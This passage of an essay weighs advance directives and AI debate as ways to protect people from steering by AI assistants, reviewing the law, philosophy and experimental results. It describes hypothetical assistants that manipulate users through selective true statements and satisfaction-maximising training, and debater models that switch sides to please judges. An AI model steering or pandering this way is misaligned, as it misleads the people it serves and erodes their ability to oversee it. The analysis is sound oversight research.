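The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* requires everyone who signs a directive to say whether they want to be able to revoke it while incapacitated. They sign before a notary or two witnesses, who can't be relatives, clinicians treating them or anyone who would profit from the treatment. Later, a court or two health professionals decide whether the person has lost capacity. The directive can authorise at most 14 days in hospital in any 21-day period. Even an irrevocable directive can't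 always keep a patient in hospital. The Washington State Legislature's *Refusal of admission to inpatient treatment* requires the hospital to discharge patients who both ask to leave and act on that request, unless it can detain them under separate laws.

German law is almost the reverse of Dutch law. Doctors must respect a patient's advance refusal of treatment even after committing the patient to hospital, but patients can't instruct doctors in advance to treat them by force under specified conditions. In England and Wales, the *Mental Health Act 2025* provides for "advance choice documents", which record people's decisions, wishes or feelings about future psychiatric care. Those provisions were not yet in force when the Act became law in December 2025.

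### Do people want these directives, and do they help?

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey of patients' views. Of 932 people with the disorder, 77% thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea. The analysis of reasons covered 565 of them. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. One wrote that self-binding "gives back the power to me". Among the 65 opponents, 40% said that what they thought during an episode was still valid. One enjoyed being manic and got important things done in that state.

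The survey probably overstates support for self-binding. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed it, and the question began by saying that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. But many respondents had come out of severe episodes, so they could compare how they thought when ill and when well. People who have changed their minds after talking to an AI may never return to their earlier view, and so may never be able to make a similar comparison.

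Few people use these directives even where the law allows it. Dwang in de zorg's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024) reports that Dutch judges issued 15,655 authorisations for compulsory care in 2023, of which about three a month, or roughly 0.2%, were based on a self-binding directive. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 people, nearly all patients or clinicians with experience of the Dutch directives. They mostly liked the directives, but complained that few professionals knew about them and that the courts were slow. Authorisation can take over four weeks, while a crisis can develop within days.

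The evidence on outcomes comes mainly from ordinary advance directives. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 394 people in France who had recently been in hospital against their will. Peer workers, who have experience of mental illness and are employed to support others, offered half of them help with a directive. In the group offered help, 54.6% completed a directive, compared with 7.1% of the control group. Over the next year, 27.0% of the group offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. Only 29 people in the group offered help used their directive in a crisis, so some of the benefit may have come from writing it or from the peer worker's support. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*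 notes that a larger study did not replicate the earlier success of jointly written crisis plans.

### Whose wishes should prevail?

The best-known dispute about binding a later self concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had found remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches and mystery novels, though she seemed to turn the pages at random. Dworkin supposes that Margo, when she was still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. He asks whether doctors should give her antibiotics if she now catches pneumonia.

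Dworkin thinks they should respect the refusal. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view of her whole life, so Dworkin thinks respecting her autonomy means following the view she formed earlier.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor who had criticised Ulysses contracts in psychiatry in the 1980s, replied in 1995 that doctors should treat Margo. Dresser doubted that most people think of their lives as a whole the way Dworkin describes. People who sign such documents may also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and if they choose wrongly, they can't correct the mistake once they find out. Margo's present life matters to her, and Dresser thought it wrong to let her die for the sake of values she no longer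 holds. Dementia may even change someone so much that it is unclear whether the earlier person has any authority over the later one.

They disagree mainly about whether authority comes from being able to judge a whole life or from being the person who now has to live it. This disagreement is hard to settle in Margo's case, but it makes little difference for someone whom an AI has influenced. Dworkin gives priority to Margo's earlier wishes because she can no longer judge her life as a whole. If a Jehovah's Witness signs a refusal of blood transfusions but later asks for one while competent, he thinks doctors should give it. The daughter is competent throughout, so both philosophers would normally follow her later decision.

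Psychiatry has a similar dispute. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes that clinicians should enforce an advance directive only once the person has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that people usually intend these contracts to apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. Enforcing a contract against a competent person is much harder to justify, and the daughter is in that situation. Someone could argue that steering makes her later decision less her own, but that argument needs a reliable test for steering, and none of the tests of legitimate influence could settle such cases.

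### Alice changes her mind

Carroll and colleagues give a more everyday example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. In a second version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. The earlier Alice would have been horrified and called this manipulation.

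How the assistant should respond depends largely on why she changed her mind. She might be hungry after a long day, the sort of temptation she had in mind when she gave the instruction. Her doctor might have told her that her health has improved and an occasional burger is fine. Or the assistant might have talked her out of worrying. She could make the same request in all three cases, and in the last two she could sincerely say that she had thought about it and no longer wanted the rule.

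If the assistant always obeys her latest request, her original instruction is useless, but if it never lets her cancel that instruction, it treats her as though she had lost the capacity to decide for herself. As a compromise, it could refuse individual orders but let her cancel the whole rule after a delay. She couldn't order a burger tonight, but in two weeks she could eat as she liked if she still wanted to. Gambling self-exclusion schemes work roughly this way. Gamblers ask betting companies to refuse their custom for a fixed period and can't withdraw the request before it ends.

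Some recent proposals for AI use related ideas, but none offers a directive that the daughter could sign to protect her own values from her assistant. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) cites Odysseus in support of "value binding", in which an AI system should generally allow people to revise its values but refuse a revision if its environment has predictably captured the person asking for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses commitment devices that would let AI agents make credible promises, for instance to avoid a risky activity as long as others do the same. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people choose an AI that can't cheat so that others will trust them, which is closer to Schelling's bargaining tactic than to Odysseus's ropes.

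### A directive the daughter could use

A workable directive for her would have to delay her decisions without overruling them, because she remains competent. It also can't commit her to a particular choice, since she doesn't yet know what she wants. But she can commit herself to a way of deciding:

1. She lists the commitments she wants to protect. She will ask her father what he wants, visit the home herself, and write down how her decision deals with each concern in her original note.
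2. She chooses a trigger. The directive takes effect if she is about to sign a permanent contract or sell her father's flat, or if she tells the assistant to drop one of her commitments. Anyone can see whether these things have happened, so nobody has to decide whether the assistant has steered her. A short emergency stay in a home doesn't count, because she can reverse it.
3. She then waits 30 days. During this time, the assistant may answer factual questions about fees or visiting hours, but it may not discuss what she should do.
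4. She names a friend as her human contact. The friend keeps the original note, reads it back to her and asks what has changed, but has no power to forbid anything. Washington's rules for witnesses are a sensible guide to whom she should choose, and they would exclude her brother.
5. After the 30 days, she can revoke the directive by writing to her friend, without having to give a reason. It also expires after six months unless she renews it.

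She also needs something outside the conversation to enforce the delay. She could keep the money for the care home's deposit in a savings account that requires 30 days' notice for withdrawals. The bank doesn't need to understand her values, and the assistant can't talk it into releasing the money early.

The delay helps to the extent that steered changes of mind fade faster than other changes. Suppose half the people who want to revoke such a directive have changed their minds for good reasons, and an assistant has steered the other half. After a month without discussing the question with an assistant, 90% of the first group and 40% of the second still want to revoke it. With these invented figures, 69% of the people who persist have good reasons, up from 50%. If people keep discussing the decision with the assistant and 85% of the second group persist, the share is only 51%. Most of the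 benefit therefore depends on the assistant staying silent about the decision.

### Blocking a real change of mind

The directive delays good changes of mind as well as bad ones. A waiting period always favours the existing arrangement, which is sometimes the most dangerous option. Suppose the daughter visits the home, asks her father, and finds that he would love to live there. The home has one room left, and another family takes it while she waits, so her father stays in the flat where he has already fallen twice.

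A directive can also become outdated, which was a common worry in the survey by Gergel and colleagues, even among some people who supported self-binding. The six-month limit reduces the problem, and the daughter could choose a shorter delay for urgent decisions. But people can't exempt every good reason in advance, because they haven't thought of some of the best ones yet. A directive that nobody could revoke would cause lock-in, as would an AI that served only a person's initial preferences.

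### Detecting steering from inside the conversation

It would be better to delay only decisions that result from steering, but then someone has to recognise the steering. That is hard even in psychiatry, where people know what to look for. One of the patients whom van Melle and colleagues interviewed had a directive that allowed "a bit of excitement", but found it difficult to say when excitement was turning into mild mania. Another patient's sister warned clinicians that something was wrong. The clinicians had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

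The sister recognised the signs because she had seen earlier episodes. The daughter's friend has no such experience of AI steering and has not read the conversations. Reading them would help the friend notice obvious pressure, but probably not notice when the assistant had chosen true points to support one side.

The directive avoids this problem by responding to contracts and instructions, so it misses steering that happens before either. The assistant could influence how she asks her father about the home. "Would you like some company during the day?" and "Would you be willing to leave your flat?" may get very different answers, and either question would meet her commitment to ask him. The assistant could also keep steering her during the 30 days by choosing which facts to give her. A stricter rule would stop it from discussing care at all, but she might then lose useful advice about his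 medication.

### An AI enforcing limits on itself

If the assistant has to enforce the directive, she relies on the source of the steering to protect her from it. The assistant decides whether her request triggers the directive and what counts as a factual question, and the training that led it to steer her may also affect those decisions. An assistant that aims to please may treat her latest request as a reasonable exception.

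The company could put the rule in a separate program that blocks certain kinds of conversation for 30 days. That would be more reliable, but the program would still have to recognise advice about care homes, and the company would control both systems. The user can also get around any limit that exists only inside one assistant. For example, Alice can phone the restaurant, and the daughter can open a competitor's app. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* makes a similar point about commitments that depend on changing an agent's internal parameters, since the user could shut the agent down.

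This is a good reason to rely on the friend and the savings account for anything important. They can slow down what the daughter does as a result of talking to another AI, though they can't stop her from talking to it.

### A directive drafted with the AI's help

Many people would ask their assistant to help them write the directive. The assistant could suggest which commitments to protect and how to word them, and the directive would preserve the assistant's influence for months. If the assistant had already persuaded the daughter that her marriage should come first, she might list that as a commitment and have to wait 30 days to drop it.

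Psychiatric patients face a version of this problem with relatives and clinicians. One ambivalent respondent in the survey by Gergel and colleagues asked, "How do you know someone else has not befriended that person for financial gain?" Scholten and colleagues suggest including a trusted person or a neutral party, such as a peer worker, when drafting the directive. Tinland and colleagues chose peer workers partly because they seemed less likely than health professionals to unduly influence patients.

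The daughter should therefore write the directive with her friend before she asks the assistant about her father's care. A charity could provide a form that suggests triggers and waiting periods and leaves the commitments for her to fill in. This would keep the assistant out of the drafting, although it would already have influenced her thinking if she had relied on it for years.

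## Letting opposing AI advocates argue before the person decides

Under this proposal, two AI systems argue for different answers and the person decides between them. The second AI might tell the daughter what the first left out, which a waiting period doesn't do. If the first gives her only the six reasons to think her father would settle at the care home, the second gains by giving her the six reasons to think he wouldn't. She then puts the chance that he would settle at 50% instead of 98%.

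Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Their game works like this:

1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
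5. One AI's win is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

### Why a short debate might be enough

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska. The other, Bob, suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them has no argument left that would change the person's mind. The person can decide without seeing every argument about Alaska and Bali, because a skilled opponent would already have raised the best objection.

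A mathematical example shows how debate could help a weak judge settle a question it couldn't answer alone. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576, or 2 to the power of 20. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also give the number in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

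Irving and colleagues compare debate with advice from a single adviser. They define H(q, x) as true if the judge accepts argument x on question q. A single adviser succeeds if there is any argument the judge would accept (∃x H(q, x)). In a debate with one reply, Alice succeeds only if she has an argument that the judge still accepts whatever Bob says (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)). Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters and enough rounds, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. They offer this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

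Debate with human judges depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. An assistant that steers with true statements isn't lying, so the daughter also needs omissions to be easier to expose than to hide. This is plausible, since an opponent who knows about an omission can expose it in one sentence.

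The judge also needs something to check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

### When rival informants tell everything

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied rival informants who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. They found that competition between the informants isn't generally enough to protect a listener who is naive or poorly informed. But the listener needs less prior knowledge and less suspicion when the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. This would help the daughter, who trusted her assistant.

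*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises one condition under which all the information comes out: whatever the truth is, at least one informant wants it known. A debate between an advocate for the care home and an advocate for the daughter's spare room could fail this condition. If a blood pressure tablet is causing her father's falls, that is a reason to change the dose and leave him in his flat, so neither advocate gains by mentioning it.

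Competition can even reduce what people learn. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better one only if it is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each company can publish a test that shows who its own drug works for, or publish nothing:

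- If neither publishes, each sells to 25% of patients.
- If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%.
- If both publish, each sells to 34%.

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies coordinated, both would publish. The problem disappears if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would then expose its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competing informants are sure to reveal no less than coordinating ones, whatever their preferences, only if each could alone reveal as much as all of them together.

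Two AIs with the same search tools come fairly close to meeting that condition, but the proof also assumes that the informants choose what to reveal at the same time. When they take turns, each may withhold information that would prompt the other to reveal something worse. The model also assumes that nobody can bury a rival's information under useless messages. An AI could easily do this when the reader is tired, so a debate needs word limits.

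### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for a randomly chosen answer, so the adviser is wrong half the time. The judge can question the adviser but doesn't hear from an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position.

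Debate had an early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read, after seeing arguments from AIs that had read the stories and could quote them. Software marked which quotations were genuine. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This suggests that if AI keeps getting more persuasive, the extra skill can help judges when an opponent argues the other side.

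People in that experiment had no stake in the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. It recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter worse than surgical ones, in 448 debates and 448 sessions with one AI adviser. The AIs could cite reference sources.

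Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten little-known scientific and technological topics. They arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Their five experiments with human judges had 507 participants, each of whom judged one topic.

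| Study | Accuracy without AI | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% before the adviser, 63.2% before the debate | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% before the adviser, 41.3% before the debate | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate did better each time, but the last result is weaker than it looks. The judges in the debate group happened to start well below 50%, so guessing again at random would have raised their score. Their final 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, and with around 90 people in each group, chance could explain debate's lead over the single adviser. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy.

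The results of the COVID-19 study also varied with people's prior beliefs. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with one adviser and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with a debate. Sceptics became more accurate with both, and the 4.7-point advantage of debate for them wasn't statistically significant.

All these comparisons favour debate in one respect, because they set it against an assistant that is wrong half the time, which few people would use. Rahman and colleagues' figures, when combined, show that judges were right in the end in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it didn't. An adviser that argued for the truth about 70% of the time would therefore have matched the debate, and a more reliable one would have done better. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, which is the daughter's situation.

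Debate hasn't always helped. According to Carro and colleagues, early experiments with short debates didn't improve people's accuracy on hard reading questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions mostly negative findings from debates about code with judges who couldn't program. Replacing the human judge with an AI doesn't reliably solve this. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

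The least encouraging evidence is that the style of an argument can sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon, padding or fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side, and those who did were less likely to vote for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon may have less effect.

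Judges in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but two of the mysteries may just have been harder. There were only four, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The two figures average close to the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment had no group without a debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped.

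### Questions without an answer key

Nobody can calculate such percentages for what a daughter owes her father. Debate also works differently on questions of value. A debate is supposed to continue until it reaches a statement that the person can judge correctly. On a question of fact, this might be a price or an inspection score. On a question of value, it might be "You owe him the care he gave you", which the daughter can check only against her own attitudes. The debate is influencing those attitudes, and her question may not have a settled answer yet.

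Even the holiday example assumes that the person can rank any two destinations consistently. Suppose the daughter prefers the care home to her spare room, her spare room to carers at the flat, and carers at the flat to the care home. Whichever option one advocate names, the other can name one she prefers, so whoever answers last wins. Perfect debaters can't fix this, because her preferences are inconsistent.

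Researchers can still test whether verdicts depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as who speaks first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 moral and other contested questions, with four AI models as debaters and a fifth as judge. When the second debater could see the first one's statement before replying, the judge favoured the second in all but one match-up. Having both write at the same time, and showing their statements in both orders, removes this advantage.

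Another test is to have the advocates swap sides. Suppose 70% of families choose the care home when model A argues for it and model B argues against it, but 50% choose it when the models trade places. The 20-point difference comes from the advocates' skill rather than the merits of the home. Ideally, the swap would make no difference.

The judge in that 2025 experiment judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and orders, and gave the same verdict about 84.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues suspect that it was largely following its prior beliefs. Even a judge who ignored every debate would score 100% on consistency. A consistency test should therefore be paired with a test of whether verdicts change when they should. For example, if the researchers add that the father has said he would love to live at the home, more people ought to choose it.

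Less polarization would be a poor third criterion for how well people have thought about a question, even though deliberative polls tend to bring partisans closer together. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that people became warmer towards the other party after talking to a chatbot from that party that agreed with them. Talking to one from their own party that disagreed with them also reduced polarization, mainly by making them cooler towards their own side. Neither conversation substantially changed their views on the issue. People can also agree because one side was more eloquent, or disagree after an excellent debate because they care about different things. It would be more informative to ask whether each side can state the other's best reason, and whether they now agree on the facts.

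A process that passed all these tests would be fairly stable and responsive, which is worthwhile. But if moral realists are right that moral questions have correct answers, the process could still reach wrong ones, because the tests would not detect a bias that both advocates share.

### Problems and possible remedies

A more skilled advocate can win with a weaker case. One model in the 2025 experiment, GPT-o3, won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates. In Khan and colleagues' study, the most common reason for a wrong verdict was that the debater with the right answer argued badly. Using two copies of the same model mostly solves this problem, but Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when arguing for what they already believed. That may help the correct answer win on factual questions, but on questions of value it favours whatever opinions the model acquired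 in training.

The advocates may also be far more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate worked best of four oversight methods, but all four worked less well as the overseen system became stronger. More rebuttals may partly offset this decline. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that one additional rebuttal made a weakened AI judge nearly as accurate as a standard one.

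Two copies of a model tend to overlook the same things. Suppose each advocate has a 10% chance of missing an important consideration. If they miss things independently, both miss it 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, both miss it 8.2% of the time, so the second advocate hardly helps. *SLMJury* (2026) similarly found that the best panel of three AI models grading answers was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

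Advocates from different companies would probably share fewer blind spots, but they are more likely to differ in skill. The best compromise may be to hold two debates, with the models switching sides for the second. Both models will have learned from much of the same human writing, so it is still worth giving them a checklist that neither wrote.

An advocate can build a long argument with a mistake somewhere inside it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this an obfuscated argument and explains that the opponent may only be able to guess where the mistake is. The judge then sees a detailed case on one side and a vague objection on the other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having the AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that the judge can verify, and reports that this helps most when the judge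 is much weaker than the AIs. This method suits a dispute about care fees, but a dispute about duty may come down to a simple point that nobody can verify.

**False balance.** Giving every view a capable advocate and equal time can make a silly view look respectable, or even as strong as its rival. One remedy is to let the advocates challenge each other. If the home has only two drawbacks, its advocate can ask the opponent for a third, and the opponent won't have one. Another is to let both AIs give the same answer, as the original rules do, but most experiments drop that rule and assign the sides.

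But advocates that choose their own answers may choose whatever the judge wants to hear. In the 2025 experiment, models often abandoned their own view when the researchers described a judge who disagreed with it. If two advocates knew the daughter was leaning towards the home, both might argue for it. Hiding her leaning from them should help, although they could guess it from how she describes the problem.

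The question "Should Dad move into a home or in with me?" leaves out the option of carers at his flat. A debate can't correct this if the rules confine both advocates to the two options given. The person could write the question before talking to any AI and keep it open-ended. The advocates should also be free to argue that it is the wrong question, and the person should decide whether to change it.

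### The daughter hears both sides

Suppose the daughter asks "What should we do about Dad's care?" without saying which way she leans. One AI has to argue for the care home, and its opponent may argue for any alternative. This rule matters because it gives the opponent a reason to mention the tablet. The opponent argues for having carers come to the flat and suggests asking the doctor about the father's medication before anyone sells anything.

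The advocate for the home replies that the father likes company and that two of his old neighbours live there. Its opponent says that he hated both his hospital stays, and asks why nobody has proposed a week's trial at the home. A single assistant that favoured the home would have had no reason to suggest a trial. The advocate for the home can't easily object to one, since refusing a fair test would look bad. By the end, the daughter has two things to do that will tell her more than either advocate could, and she should also ask her father what he wants.

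They then argue about what she owes him. One says that being a good daughter is different from being his nurse, and the other brings up the years he spent looking after her. She now reads both remarks, whereas her original assistant made only the first, which favoured the care home. But each advocate has picked the version of its argument most likely to move her, and she may side with whichever she read last. Rathje and colleagues found that people thought chatbots that challenged them were biased, so she may also dismiss the advocate she disagrees with.

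She could get some idea of how much the order mattered by giving her brother the same debate with the statements in reverse order. Before they discuss it, each would write down which point mattered most. If they both write that their father would be lonely in the flat, they can ask him about that. If each has picked the last thing they read, they should probably wait before deciding.
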